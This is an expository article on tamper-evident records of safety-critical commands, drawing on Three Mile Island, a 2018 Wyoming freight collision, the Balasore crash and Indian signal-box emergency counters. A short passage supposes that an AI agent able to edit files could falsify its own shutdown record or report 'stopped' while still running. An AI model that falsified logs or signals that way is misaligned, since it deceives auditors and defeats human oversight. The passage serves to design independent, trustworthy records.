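# Tamper-evident hardware records of safety-critical control actions

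## What it means to record that a command was carried out

Railways, ships, aircraft, power grids, chemical plants and nuclear sites keep records of actions that their safety depends on, such as applying a brake, closing a valve or shutting down a reactor. Engineers use these records to find faults, and accident investigators use them to work out who ordered what and whether the machinery responded. A control command is an instruction, from a person or an automatic controller, to change the state of equipment. A tamper-evident hardware record stores such commands, and what followed from them, in a physical device designed so that any later alteration leaves a trace. The trace matters most when the equipment's operator would prefer a different account of events. The same problem now arises with commands that stop or restrict AI systems.

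An untampered record can still mislead if it records the wrong thing. The best-known example is an indicator light in a nuclear control room.

### The light at Three Mile Island

At 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m. on March 28, 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of Unit 2 at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to let out steam and water, as designed. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had dropped far enough for the valve to close. The electric power that had opened it went off, but the valve stayed open.

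The control panel at Three Mile Island had a light for the relief valve. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the light showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators believed the valve had shut and did not heed other signs that it was open. They stopped the leak at 6:22 a.m. by closing a backup valve, 2 hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant, over a third of the system's capacity, escaped through the open valve and through a let-down line that the operators were using to drain water because they thought the system had too much.

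The plant had installed the light because the relief valve had stuck open once before, about a year earlier. The light was meant to guard against that failure, but it tracked the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's actual position.

Operators in the same room could check the temperature of the drain pipe below the valve, which was better evidence of whether the valve was open. One of the plant's emergency procedures treated 200°F as the sign of an open valve, and recorded data put the pipe as high as 285°F. But a small leak normally kept the pipe close to 200°F, and the shift supervisor attributed the extra heat to the valve having opened briefly. The reading was ambiguous, and the operators relied instead on a clear indication of something other than the valve's position.

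Nobody falsified anything, but a recorder wired to that light would have given investigators the same wrong information the operators had, even with a perfect clock and an unbroken seal.

### Four events between command and effect

The relief valve case shows four separate events that everyday speech treats as one. A person or controller issues a command, the equipment receives it, the equipment changes state (which engineers call actuation), and the process itself changes as a result. For the relief valve, actuation would have been the valve moving to its closed position, and the effect would have been an end to the flow down the drain pipe. The light tracked the issuing of the command and at most its receipt, while the pipe's temperature, though ambiguous, depended on the effect. A feedback signal is a measurement of actuation or effect rather than a copy of the command.

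The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded to this gap by asking every licensed plant and every applicant to fit relief and safety valves with position indication in the control room, an item still in the NRC's *Task II.D*. The NRC's *References and Guidance* lists the rule for later plants as "Direct Indication of Relief and Safety Valve Position", where the important word is "direct". Researchers at EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, evaluated another method, which uses acoustic sensors on the outside of the valve or its piping to detect steam rushing through an open valve, because this is far louder than the background noise of a shut one. These sensors have no connection to the closing signal, so a fault in the command circuit cannot make them agree with the command.

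Feedback signals also fail. A US Department of Energy standard, DOE (1993), warns that faults in a sensor, its signal transmission or the display can make valve-position lights wrong, and that some of these faults have gone unnoticed for a significant time. It therefore favors checking the valve in person. In 1985, NRC staff searched plants' event reports and concluded that wrong position indications were too rare to justify relying on local checks alone. That may well be right for day-to-day plant operation, but event reports include only faults that somebody noticed and reported, so the search could not count the unnoticed faults that the DOE standard warns about.

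### An emergency brake that reached nine cars

A railway accident in Wyoming shows how the chain can break at more than one point during a single emergency stop. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the accident in *Collision of Union Pacific Railroad Train MGRCY04 with a Stationary Train* (2020). On October 4, 2018, a freight train of 3 locomotives and 105 cars, weighing 12,417 tons, was gaining speed on a long downhill grade despite a full application of the ordinary brakes. At 7:34:56 p.m., at 28 mph, the engineer applied the emergency brake, and the locomotive's recorder logged the action.

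The brake command could travel by two routes. A pipe of compressed air runs the length of such a train, and a sudden release of pressure at the front makes each car in turn apply its brakes. At the same moment, a radio in the locomotive signals a device on the last car to vent the pipe from the rear, so a blockage anywhere along the pipe should not keep the cars behind it from braking. That evening both routes failed. Something restricted the pipe between the ninth and tenth cars, and the rear device never received the radio command, probably because the train's length, the curves and the terrain blocked the signal. The locomotive's radio was built to repeat the command every second for two minutes if it received no acknowledgement, and then stop. Pulling the brake again within those two minutes would not have extended them.

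The brakes came on in the first nine cars. A trackside detector recorded hotter wheels on those cars than on the rest of the train, and investigators found wheels in the wreckage that had turned blue from heat and brake shoes whose friction material had burnt off. Those nine cars received the command and braked about as hard as they could, but the train kept accelerating. It hit a stationary train at about 55 mph, 5 minutes and 3 seconds after the engineer's action. Both crew members on the moving train died.

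The log entry for 7:34:56 shows only that the command was sent. The brakes worked on the nine cars that received it, but this did not mean that the other 96 cars had received it or that the train would slow. The radio's designers did not accept an acknowledgement as proof that the brakes had come on. If the rear device acknowledges an emergency command but the air pressure there does not fall below 5 psi, the locomotive resends the command every four seconds.

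Failures like this are uncommon but not unheard of. Seven weeks later, a kinked air hose caused the same blockage on another Union Pacific train west of Cheyenne, and the crew's radio command reached the rear of the train only on the third attempt. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R04V0100* describes a 2004 case in British Columbia in which a crew applied the emergency brakes after the service brakes failed to slow their train, but the train still did not slow.

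### Exposing an alteration and preventing one

An event recorder, which stores time-stamped signals from equipment for later investigation, logged the engineer's action. The United States Code's *Event recorders* defines the term for trains as a device that records speed, throttle position, brake application and brake operations, among other things, and that "is designed to resist tampering".

A sealed counter records only the number of operations. It advances with each one, and nobody can set it back without breaking a seal or leaving some other trace. If an inspector reads 17 in spring and 18 in autumn, one operation took place in between, but the counter doesn't show the exact time or who carried it out.

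The American statute uses the verb "resist", but resisting tampering is different from revealing it. A tamper-resistant device makes alteration difficult, whether or not the attempt leaves a mark. A tamper-evident device leaves a mark that an inspector can find, but may do nothing to stop the alteration. A steel box with a good lock is tamper-resistant, but a skilled locksmith can open it, change what is inside and leave it looking as it did before. A strip of brittle paper glued across the lid stops nobody, but it tears when the box is opened. The lock is more useful to an operator worried about vandals, while the paper may be more useful to someone who arrives months later and has to decide whether to believe the contents.

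Tamper evidence has limits, though. Somebody has to inspect the strip and know what the original looked like, or a forged replacement will pass. A torn strip does not bring back the data. An operator who would rather explain a torn strip than a true record can also tear it deliberately. Tamper evidence therefore deters only where the consequences of a broken seal are about as bad for its owner as those of the worst thing the record could have held. Digital logs use hash chains for the same purpose as the strip. Each entry includes a cryptographic digest of the one before, so changing an entry breaks the links after it.

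These records are for an outside auditor, an investigator who neither operates the equipment nor answers to its operator. The NTSB, an independent federal agency, filled that role in Wyoming.

### Who might want a false record, and when they could act

An operator may want to falsify the record to hide a stop that came late or never came. A manufacturer may want to hide that its valve or brake failed to respond, and an intruder may want an attack to pass for a fault or go unnoticed. The controlled system itself can produce a false record if the software that is supposed to stop also writes the entry saying that it has stopped. In ordinary machinery this can happen without any motive, when a controller logs its own instruction as though it were a measurement. If the system is an AI agent that can edit files on the machine it runs on, an auditor has to allow for something closer to deliberate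 falsification.

The earliest opportunity to falsify a record comes before the recorder has stored anything. An operator can disconnect a sensor, or give the command by a route that the recorder does not monitor. A manufacturer decides which signal the recorder receives. An intruder with access to the control network can send the recorder false readings, and a controlled system can send a "stopped" signal while it is still running. This is the worst case for an auditor, because everything after that point works as it should, so the seal is intact and the digests match even though the record is false.

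Once the entries are in storage, the operator usually has the best opportunity to tamper with them, because the device is on the operator's premises and may stay there for weeks before anyone asks for it. In that time the operator can delete entries, swap the unit for another, or let it run until new data overwrite the old. A manufacturer can reach the stored entries through maintenance access or a software update, and an intruder can reach them through physical entry or a network connection. The controlled system can alter them only if it has permission to write to the storage, which is a good reason to withhold that permission. Seals and hash chains are most useful at this stage.

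The last opportunity to misrepresent the record comes when it is read out. A program must convert the stored numbers into speeds, pressures and times, and if the manufacturer supplies the only such program, the auditor sees whatever it displays. An operator who downloads the data can hand over only part of it. An intruder can alter the copy on a laptop without changing the original. An auditor who reads the log through the controlled system's own interface relies on that system to display it accurately. Having someone else take a second copy directly from the storage device is an inexpensive way to detect most of these problems.

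### What an auditor asks

An auditor wants to know whether someone gave the command, who gave it and when, whether the equipment responded, whether the response was enough, and whether the record is complete. The two accidents show that a record can provide better evidence on some of these points than on others.

The Wyoming recorder timed the emergency command to the second, but it could not show when radio contact was lost. It logged a loss of contact at 7:35:11, 15 seconds after the command. That message appears when an emergency command goes 15 seconds without acknowledgement or when contact has been lost for 16 minutes and 30 seconds. The NTSB concluded that the link might have been dead since 7:18:41, before the crew knew they would need it.

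Who acted is often the hardest thing to establish, because most signals record the position of a control and not who moved it. The Three Mile Island inquiry knew to the minute when the backup valve was closed, but could not determine who decided to close it. The reactor supplier's representative remembered asking about the valve on a conference call. Edward Frederick, one of the operators, testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, and also that he and his fellow operators had run out of other ideas.

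A second puzzle from the same morning shows that a simple device can narrow down what happened. Eight minutes into the accident, the crew found two valves shut on the emergency water lines to the steam generators. Staff had closed them for a test two days before. The inquiry could not establish whether the valves had stayed shut since the test or whether someone had reopened them and later shut them again by mistake, from the control room or from another control point. A sealed counter on each valve, read at the start of the test, would have recorded one movement if the valve had stayed shut and three if someone had reopened and closed it. It would not have shown which control point the second closure came from.

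The Wyoming investigators relied largely on evidence from outside the locomotive's recorder to learn whether the equipment responded and whether that response was enough. They used the trackside detector, the burnt brake shoes, and a data logger in the rear device, which showed that the drop in air pressure never reached that device.

Completeness is the easiest question to forget, since a missing entry is hard to notice. The Three Mile Island computer printed alarms on paper, and during the accident the printer fell more than two hours behind events and at one point jammed, which permanently lost information. The inquiry relied instead on a data recorder that the reactor's supplier had installed temporarily for the plant's start-up and never removed, though no regulation required it. In Wyoming, the event recorder left out every loss of radio contact shorter than 16 and a half minutes because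 the rules did not count those as failures. A separate computer log on the same locomotive captured several of them, but an auditor with only the event recorder would have seen no sign of them.

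## Which signal the recorder captures

An event recorder stores only the signals wired to it. Two recorders of the same make, with equally good seals, can therefore give an investigator very different evidence about the same event, depending on where in the machinery each wire begins. Railway points, the movable rails that steer a train from one track to another, illustrate the choices because the path from the button to the rails is long and an engineer can connect a recorder almost anywhere along it.

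### From the button to the rails and back

*Degradation Detection Method for Railway Point Machines* (2018) describes the outward half of that path, in which an indoor console issues an instruction, control circuits carry it outside, and an electric point machine moves the rails between their "normal" and "reverse" positions. The console is part of the interlocking, the safety logic that keeps a signal at red unless the points ahead are set for the route and locked.

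The first place to tap this path is the button, where a record shows that a contact closed at a certain moment. It does not show who closed it, and the same limit applies to records of the fuel switches on Air India flight 171, which crashed in June 2025. It also does not show that the interlocking accepted the request, because an interlocking normally refuses to move points while a train is standing on them. A tap on the interlocking's output shows that the command passed this check and left the building. A tap on the motor's supply shows that the machine drew power, which is much stronger evidence that the points moved, although a motor can also run when the rod between it and the rails is broken.

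The return half starts at the rails, which are linked to contacts that close when the points have reached the end of their travel and locked. Current then flows through the contacts and along a cable to a relay, an electrically operated switch, in the station. The interlocking reads the relay, and a data logger stores its state. At any connection between the rails and the logger, a fault or a person with a short piece of wire can produce a "normal" signal while the rails are in the reverse position.

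Evidence of both the command and the response therefore improves as the tap moves outward from the control room. However, trackside equipment gets wet, hot and shaken, and is far from the nearest technician. The control room is the cheapest place for a recorder, but both kinds of evidence are weakest there.

Newer machinery often replaces individual wires with a data bus, a shared cable on which computers broadcast messages. A controller converts the sensor's voltage into a number and broadcasts it, and the recorder copies the number to memory. This makes it easy to record hundreds of signals, but the recorder stores only the controller's version of each measurement. If the sensor fails, some controllers keep sending the last good value or a default. An auditor can't distinguish that number from a real measurement unless the message also includes a validity flag and the recorder stores it.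 The auditor therefore also needs a document that traces each recorded value to its source, if only to check that the controller doesn't report its own commands as measurements.

### What recorder rules ask for

Ships must carry such a document inside the recorder. IMO's *Adoption of Revised Performance Standards for Shipborne Voyage Data Recorders (VDRs)* (2012), issued by the UN's shipping agency as resolution MSC.333(90), covers recorders installed from July 2014. It calls for a block of configuration data giving each sensor's maker, type, version and location, and how to interpret its output. The recorder keeps this block permanently, and only an authorized person may change it, after the installation has changed.

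The standard requires the recorder to capture both the rudder order and the response, along with the control station, mode and power units in use. A guide to these recorders from the standards body ISO (2016) treats orders and responses from the automatic heading or track control separately from those from the steering system. This may let an investigator tell whether the autopilot gave a wrong order or the steering gear failed to carry out a correct one.

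The engine requirement is looser. The recorder must store the position of the engine telegraph, the lever with which the bridge orders engine power, or of any direct controls. It must also store the feedback indications on the bridge, but only "if fitted", so a ship without such an indicator can meet this item with a record of orders alone. If there is an indicator, the recorder stores what it showed the bridge. The standard takes the same approach to watertight doors, hull openings and the radar picture. Such records suit an inquiry into whether the officers acted sensibly on the information they had. To find out whether a propeller reversed, an investigator also has to know what drives the indicator, because one wired to the order would show only what was ordered, as at Three Mile Island.

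The American locomotive rule, 49 CFR 229.135, separates command from response most clearly at the rear of the train. On newer locomotives, the recorder must store the emergency command to the end-of-train device separately from the emergency application. It must also store the brake pipe pressure at the rear. The rule also requires a way to tell whether the engineer's controls or an on-board computer applied the brakes. It does not require measuring the braking force on each car, so investigators in Wyoming had to examine wheels and brake shoes.

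US rules for flight data recorders on modern airliners list the pilots' control inputs and the positions of the control surfaces as separate parameters. The rule for cars, 49 CFR 563, is the weakest of the four on this point. It applies to any car whose maker has fitted an event data recorder, and it defines the brake entry as the on-or-off state of a device that detects whether the driver pressed the pedal. A December 2024 amendment extends the pre-crash record from 5 seconds to 20 and raises the sampling rate, but it does not change the brake entry.

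| Equipment | Command | Response of the equipment | Evidence of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's rudder | Rudder order, control station and mode | Rudder response | Heading and position |
| Ship's engines | Telegraph or control position | Bridge feedback indications, if fitted | Speed |
| US locomotive, train brakes | Brake application and whether a computer was involved | No force measurement for each car | Train speed |
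| US locomotive, end-of-train device | Emergency command | Emergency application and rear brake-pipe pressure | Train speed |
| Airliner | Pilots' control inputs | Control-surface positions | Attitude and acceleration |
| Car | Brake pedal on or off | No required measure of braking force | Vehicle speed and change in velocity during the crash |

The gap in the car's row matters in court because the required brake and speed entries cannot distinguish a driver's error from a defect. If one driver rests a foot lightly on the pedal and another pushes it to the floor in a car whose brakes have failed, both recorders store "on" and a speed that hardly falls. Recording the pressure in the brake lines would do much to distinguish the two cases. Many cars already have a sensor for this pressure as part of their stability control, but the rule does not require manufacturers to record its readings.

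### Position switches on shutoff valves

Refineries and chemical plants must also choose which signal to record at each emergency shutoff valve. In a common design, compressed air holds the valve open against a spring. To close it, the safety controller cuts the current to a small pilot valve, the air escapes, and the spring drives the main valve shut. A log of the controller's output shows only that the current stopped. The main valve may still be open because the pilot valve jammed, or because the main valve itself stuck after standing open for two years.

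Engineers fit position switches, usually one for each end of the valve's travel. A pair of switches can record four states, two of which are the ordinary "open" and "closed". If neither switch is on, the valve is moving or stuck partway, or a switch has failed. If both are on, a switch or its wiring must be faulty. A single "closed" switch provides much less information, because a dead switch gives the same signal as an open valve. The interval between the two switches' signals also gives the travel time, and a valve that takes longer each year will probably stick eventually.

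The switch can still indicate the wrong valve position. Installers often mount it on the actuator, which supplies the force, because it is easy to reach there. If the coupling between actuator and valve breaks, the actuator completes its stroke and trips the switch while the valve stays where it was. A switch set to trip slightly early will show "closed" while a gap remains. Even a correct position signal doesn't show whether flow has stopped, because a valve with a scratched seat can leak when fully shut. Checking that requires a measurement in the pipe, such as downstream pressure or flow.

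Testing a valve's whole stroke usually interrupts production, so operators rarely do it. Between full tests they can run a partial-stroke test, which moves the valve a short way, typically 10 to 20 percent of its travel, and brings it back without stopping the process. This detects valves that have stuck open, but not ones that jam halfway or fail to seal.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a partial-stroke test helps. Suppose a valve develops a hidden, dangerous fault once in 50 years on average, or 0.02 times a year, and the operator runs a full test every four years. A fault begins, on average, midway between two tests, so the chance that the valve is faulty at a random moment is about 0.02 × 4 ÷ 2, or 4 percent. If the operator adds a monthly partial-stroke test that finds 60 percent of such faults, those faults contribute 0.6 × 0.02 × (1/12) ÷ 2, or 0.05 percent. The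 faults it cannot find contribute 0.4 × 0.02 × 4 ÷ 2, or 1.6 percent. The total drops from 4 to 1.65 percent, almost all of it from faults that partial tests cannot find.

A log of partial-stroke tests shows an auditor that the valve could leave its open position on certain dates. Even this depends on where the instrument measures travel, because a sensor on the actuator, like a switch there, can register movement when the valve has not moved. A better log records air pressure against distance moved. If the actuator has come loose from the valve, it no longer has to overcome the valve's friction, so the pressure curve changes even if the travel reading looks normal.

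### The Balasore collision

On June 2, 2023, a wrong feedback signal led to one of India's worst railway accidents, at Bahanaga Bazar station near Balasore, Odisha. According to an abstract of the official inquiry (Commission of Railway Safety, 2026), a goods train loaded with iron ore arrived at about 6:34 p.m. and stopped on the loop line, a side track where one train waits for another to pass. At about 6:52 the signals cleared for the Coromandel Express to run straight through on the main line.

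The express approached at 128 km/h. Its signal was green for the main line, but crossover 17A/B, which connects the two tracks and has points at both ends, was set toward the loop. At about 6:56 the express ran into the standing goods train. Twenty-one coaches derailed or overturned, and some struck the last two coaches of a passenger train on the neighboring track. At least 293 people died, according to Business Standard's *'Lapses at multiple levels'*.

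An interlocking is meant to prevent this combination of signal and points. The electronic interlocking at Bahanaga Bazar took the position of the crossover from a detection circuit. Frontline quotes the commissioner's report on a "false feed" that reached the interlocking's logic for 17A/B. Faulty wiring indicated that the points were in the "normal" position when they had not moved there, and the interlocking responded correctly to that input by giving a green signal.

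Business Standard, citing The Indian Express's account of the inquiry report, traces the wiring errors to a trackside connection box at a level crossing. In 2015 the railway approved a new wiring diagram, but nobody changed the labels in the box to match. In 2018 staff moved the circuit that detects the position of the points to a different place in the box without correcting the labels or the diagram. The Commission of Railway Safety blames the collision on these alterations and on lapses during work to replace the electric barrier at level crossing 94.

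The station's data logger took its information from the same installation, so it too showed the points in their normal position. The Wire's *Odisha Train Crash* reports that Mahanta, a member of an inquiry panel, wrote a dissent note accepting the logger's record and arguing that the express had derailed at the level crossing, before it reached the points. Officials replied that the train's own log showed it entering the loop at 128 km/h and stopping within seconds. Frontline describes similar reasoning in the commissioner's report, which says that a train that had already derailed would have been slowing down before the impact.

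Mahanta's reading was natural for someone who trusted the logger, and even a complete, unaltered file would have supported it. A speed record from the train, whose sensors had no connection to the station's wiring, settled the matter.

The timing was also a clue. According to Business Standard, about ten minutes before the collision the station master ordered the points switched from the loop to the main line, and the indication changed at once. The points normally needed 13 to 14 seconds. The station master had volunteered to the inquiry that 7 to 15 seconds was usual. According to the commissioner's report, he should have noticed and kept the signal at red. That may be asking a lot of a busy man whose panel showed what he expected. A computer could easily have calculated the delay and compared it with the usual time.

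The Free Press Journal's *Flaws In Railway Signalling System In The Aftermath Of Balasore Railway Tragedy* describes an earlier, related proposal. In a November 2018 report, Pathak, the safety commissioner for the northern circle, asked the railways to set a time limit and a number of attempts after which unresponsive points would count as failed, and to change the data loggers' software to match. Such a limit detects points that respond too slowly. At Bahanaga Bazar the response came too fast, so the software would also have needed a minimum time.

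A similar mismatch had occurred in the same railway division on May 16, 2022, when a train at Bankra Nayabaj took a different route from the one its signals showed. According to the commissioner's report, as quoted in Frontline, wrong wiring and a cable fault caused that incident, and proper corrective measures afterward would have prevented the collision a year later.

### Keeping feedback independent of the command

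Feedback counts as evidence only if it reaches the recorder by a path that the command, and faults in the command's circuits, cannot influence. The light at Three Mile Island had no such path. Bahanaga Bazar is the harder case because the points had their own contacts and detection circuit, but the detection circuit lost its independence in the wiring between the rails and the interlocking.

Indian Railways' *Relay & Electronic Interlocking* requires circuits in which a cross connection or short circuit cannot move the points or falsely indicate their position. It forbids a common return wire in vital circuits because stray current could pass through it from one circuit into another. Each end of a crossover must have its own machine, with the two detectors in series, so that current has to pass through both before the crossover counts as set. This arrangement protects well against a broken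 wire or a single set of points that fails to move, but not against current that bypasses the detectors by entering the circuit after them.

Under another rule, signal circuits "may" check that the relays commanding the points agree with the relays indicating their position before a signal clears. This check would have passed at Bahanaga Bazar, where the station master had commanded "normal" and the indication was "normal". Comparing command with feedback exposes equipment that failed to respond, but not false feedback that matches the command, which is the kind a dishonest operator would want to produce.

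The value of a second feedback path depends heavily on how much it shares with the first. Suppose each of two paths wrongly shows "done" once in 1,000 operations. If their faults are independent, both will be wrong together about once in a million operations. But reliability engineers usually assume that some fraction of faults affects both paths at once, through a shared cable, power supply or installation mistake. If that fraction is only 5 percent, both paths fail together about 0.05 × 0.001 of the time, or once in 20,000 operations. The second path then makes a false "done" about 20 times less likely, instead of 1,000 times, and making either sensor more elaborate would not recover the difference.

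The main objection to independence is that thousands of existing stations would need new equipment and would wait a long time for it. The commissioner recommended a separate detection cable for each set of points or crossover, with no intermediate connections where wires could get mixed up. According to the Commission of Railway Safety's abstract, the railway replied that this would be feasible with "direct drive", a system still under trial.

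Every added sensor can also fail and produce a false "not done". If the interlocking stops trains whenever two sensors disagree, a second sensor brings more stoppages. The commissioner accepted the risk of more stoppages for one condition. If the relays for "normal" and "reverse" are both energized, he wanted all signals over those points held at red and the system shut down. The railway responded in August 2024 with a revised detection circuit. It rejected another proposal, under which the interlocking would not generate a command to move points to "normal" if the indication relay was already at "normal". The railway cited only "undesirable scenarios" in its reply. One possibility is that the relay falsely shows "normal" and the interlocking withholds a command that might have moved the rails.

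These drawbacks matter less for a recorder than for a control system. A control system has to decide at once which of two conflicting signals to act on, and a wrong decision stops trains or endangers them. A recorder can store both signals and leave the conflict for an auditor to resolve. It still has to connect to working equipment, though, and a badly made connection can cause a fault. For ships, the IMO requires that a recorder's connections not degrade the equipment they monitor, even when the recorder is faulty. In practice, this calls for electrically isolated taps that can read a circuit but cannot feed current into it.

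The commissioner's recommendations on logging follow this cheaper route. The commissioner recommended that the station's data logger record the physical relays separately. That would show whether the interlocking's software had read a relay correctly, but at Bahanaga Bazar a relay energized by the false feed would have repeated the error. The commissioner also recommended logging units in the trackside huts at the ends of the station, so that staff can compare the state of the equipment at both ends of the cable. The second measure is more useful, provided the outer unit connects on the rail side of any place where wires could be crossed. The railway issued instructions on both in June 2023.

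Other independent evidence may cost even less. A log of the point motor's current would usually show a rise while the points were moving, so a "normal" indication that arrived without one would be suspicious. The locomotive's speed record already existed. Neither record needs a second position sensor, and a fault in the detection circuit alone would leave both intact.

Two separately wired paths are not independent if the same people connect both from the same wrong drawing. An installer working from the labels in that trackside box could have laid a second detection cable and connected it to the wrong terminals too. The commissioner's first recommendation was therefore a drive to update the wiring diagrams and the labels on site. He also wanted a separate team to test altered circuits before they went back into service. For points, this means moving the rails and having someone beside the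 track confirm their position.

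## Sealed counters for emergency operations

At Bahanaga Bazar, a wiring fault made the interlocking too permissive. Signal engineers try to design circuits so that faults make them too restrictive instead. Indian Railways, for instance, requires that any failure in a signal's control circuit make the signal more restrictive than intended. Broken equipment can then hold up trains even when the line is clear, so staff need a way to override the interlocking. Each override removes a protection when something has already gone wrong, so the railway needs to know how often staff use one. A small counter that nobody can reset records that number.

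### How the wheel advances

An electromechanical counter is a row of numbered wheels behind a window, with an electromagnet beside them. When a contact in the control circuit closes, current flows through the electromagnet's coil, and the magnet pulls in a hinged iron lever with a hook that turns the units wheel by one tooth. When the current stops, a spring returns the lever, and a catch keeps the wheel from turning back with it. Each full turn of the units wheel moves the tens wheel one place, and so on along the row. A counter for emergency operations lacks the reset knob found on many general-purpose counters, so the number only rises until every wheel shows 9, and the next pulse returns it to zero.

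The pulse has to last long enough to move the counter's wheels. For one motor-driven model, Veeder Root's *15537-070 Datasheet* gives 40 milliseconds as a pulse that registers one count. This slow response also helps prevent false counts. Switch contacts often bounce as they close, making and breaking the circuit several times within a few milliseconds. A fast electronic counter without a filter can count every bounce, but heavy wheels usually respond too slowly to register them.

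### What each counted operation overrides

The Indian signal engineering manual requires counters for three kinds of operation. The first moves points when their track circuit has failed. A track circuit passes a small current through the rails, and a train's wheels short the rails together, so the interlocking treats a loss of current as a train. A broken wire also cuts the current, and the interlocking then prevents the points from moving even if no train is there. Where the railway has fitted an emergency button, the operator can still move the points, provided no route has locked them. The operation then relies on the operator's belief that no train is standing on the points, instead of on the track circuit.

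The manual requires staff to keep the emergency button sealed and a counter to record each operation. The counter is needed because a broken seal shows only that someone could have used the button, and an operator can press it any number of times before a technician reseals it.

The second operation cancels a route after its signal has cleared. A driver who has seen a green signal may be too close to stop, so the interlocking holds the route for the approaching train. In an emergency, the operator can return the signal to red and release the route after a delay, provided the train has not passed the signal by then. A light on the panel flashes for two minutes while the operator waits. The delay protects the train in place of the lock, since by the end of it an approaching train should have either stopped at the signal or passed it. Each cancellation is recorded on a counter and in a written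 register maintained by a representative of the traffic staff.

The third operation withdraws a "slot", the permission that a signal needs from another place, such as a neighboring signal cabin or a level crossing. A driver may already be relying on that permission, so the route stays locked for a set time after the cancellation. Slot cancellations have their own counter because an auditor could not tell from a shared total of overrides which protection the staff had removed.

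German signal boxes have a similar category of "auxiliary operations". Buffl's *Wann sind Hilfsbedienungen notwendig?*, a set of informal study cards, lists releasing a route, moving points and resetting axle counters among them, and describes them as high-risk interventions in the signal box's safety logic. The operator must register and acknowledge each one in a printer log. Unlike a dial, a printed line can show the time and type of operation. But if a sheet goes missing, the remaining sheets may not show how many operations it recorded.

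### Breaking the seal at Keutguda

These Indian clauses come from an older edition of the manual. The Railway Board, the government body in charge of the network, now amends the July 2021 edition. The latest amendment among the documents reviewed here is the Board's *Indian Railway Signal Engineering Manual Addendum and Corrigendum Slip No. 7* (2025). East Coast Railway's *Station Working Rules of Keutguda (KTGA)* (2024) show that the counters remain in service. Staff at Keutguda, a small station with an electronic interlocking on the single line between Koraput and Rayagada, use counters to record five kinds of emergency operation.

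To release a route there, the station master puts the signal back to red, breaks the seal on the emergency button, presses that button, and then presses the button for the signal. A white light flashes for 120 seconds. If the route's strip of lights then goes out, the route is free; if it stays lit, the release has failed. The station master writes the counter's new number in a register, the station diary and the train signal register, and immediately asks the signal and telecommunications staff to reseal the button. A second department therefore learns of each broken seal, as long as the station master makes that request.

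Another counter records emergency releases of the crank handle, which is used to move points by hand when the motor fails. The interlocking normally keeps the handle locked while a route over those points is set. The emergency release frees the handle after the same 120 seconds, and the signals over the points stay locked at red while it is out.

A third counter records each use of a "calling-on" signal, which lets a train move slowly past a main signal that has failed, or enter a line that another train occupies. The train must first stop at the main signal, and the calling-on signal clears 60 seconds after the station master selects it. Using the signal overrides the check that the line ahead is empty.

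The last two counters record resets of the axle counters, one for the section of line on each side of the station. An axle counter compares the number of wheels that enter a section with the number that leave, and shows the section as occupied if they differ. A reset declares the section empty. If the numbers differed because a wagon broke loose and stayed behind, the next train could run into it. The station master at the receiving end must therefore confirm that the whole train has arrived, and the reset works only if the station masters at both ends cooperate.

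Many emergency operations are harmless. At Keutguda the interlocking locks a route as soon as its signal clears, whether or not a train is approaching, so a station master who changes the order of two trains may have to use the emergency release. A high count can result from frequent changes of plan or a failing track circuit as easily as from recklessness, and someone has to read the reasons in the register to tell which.

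That job falls to the railway's own officers. The Railway Board's *Ensuring Safety of Signaling System* (2025), a letter to the heads of all the zones, calls on supervisors and officers to review during inspections whether staff had valid reasons for their emergency operations. Indian Railways' *MoM of Signal Incidences VC, held on 15.04.2025* (2025) records that, a month earlier, a video conference on signal failures called for a defined procedure for emergency route release that conforms to the manual. Presumably, some stations' rules did not conform. The officers' inspection notes are also useful to a later outside auditor, because each reading they write down records the count on a known date.

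### Reconciling the counter with the register

Suppose an inspector reads 0417 on one visit and 0421 on the next, and the register has three entries for the period between. The counter advanced four times, so if it worked properly, one operation was not registered. The inspector can't tell from the two readings alone when that operation happened or who performed it.

Subtraction needs a small correction when the counter has passed its highest number. For a counter with *d* digits, a first reading *R*₁ and a second reading *R*₂, the number of operations is

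*N* = (*R*₂ − *R*₁) mod 10^*d*

The number of operations between two readings is the later reading minus the earlier one, plus 10^*d* if the result is negative, where *d* is the number of digits on the counter. If a four-digit counter goes from 9998 to 0003, subtracting gives −9995, and adding 10,000 gives 5 operations. The true number could also be 10,005 or 20,005, because the counter returns to the same reading every 10,000 operations. At a station with a few operations a week, reading the counter once a year is enough to rule out these higher numbers.

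The Keutguda practice of writing the new counter number beside each entry lets an auditor identify missing entries as well as check the total. If the three entries carry the numbers 0418, 0419 and 0421, then operation 0420 is missing and took place between the second and third entries. When a station master skips an entry, the next person to use the button finds the counter two ahead of the last number in the book. That person can report the gap or write down a false number, but if they write a false number, the counter will still be one ahead of the book when an inspector arrives.

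Reading the counter at each shift change narrows the interval even if nobody numbers the entries. The figures below are invented and assume a station with three shifts a day.

| Time of reading | Counter | Operations since last reading | Register entries in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 06:00 | 0417 | | |
| Monday 14:00 | 0418 | 1 | 1 |
| Monday 22:00 | 0418 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday 06:00 | 0420 | 2 | 1 |
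| Tuesday 14:00 | 0421 | 1 | 1 |

The unregistered operation took place on Monday night. With only monthly readings, the auditor would have had to search 720 hours instead of eight. Knowing the shift also identifies who was responsible for the panel, though somebody else may have pressed the button. Keutguda has one station master and one pointsman on duty at a time, and under the manual nobody can change a route or move points from the panel once the station master has taken out the key.

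Shift readings also limit how far anyone can falsify a time in the register. If the night station master dates an operation to the previous afternoon, the afternoon shift has one entry more than its counter readings show, and the night shift has one fewer. A false time within the same shift passes unnoticed, as does a false reading that both station masters agree on. However, the station master coming on duty has a good reason to refuse a false reading, because any shortfall will appear in their own shift's figures.

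All of this depends on the first reading. If 0417 comes from the station's own logbook, someone can alter the entry. An inspector who writes the number down and takes the note away has an external anchor, which is a value from the record held by someone who does not control the record.

### Where the pulse comes from

As with an event recorder, what the counter records depends on where it is wired. If the button triggers it, it also counts failed attempts. At Keutguda, that would include a release after which the route stayed locked. If the station master registered only successful releases, the counter would then show a higher total than the register even if nobody had hidden anything. A counter triggered by the points after they had moved would omit failed attempts. An auditor needs a count of attempts to check on the operator and a count of movements to work out which way the points lay.

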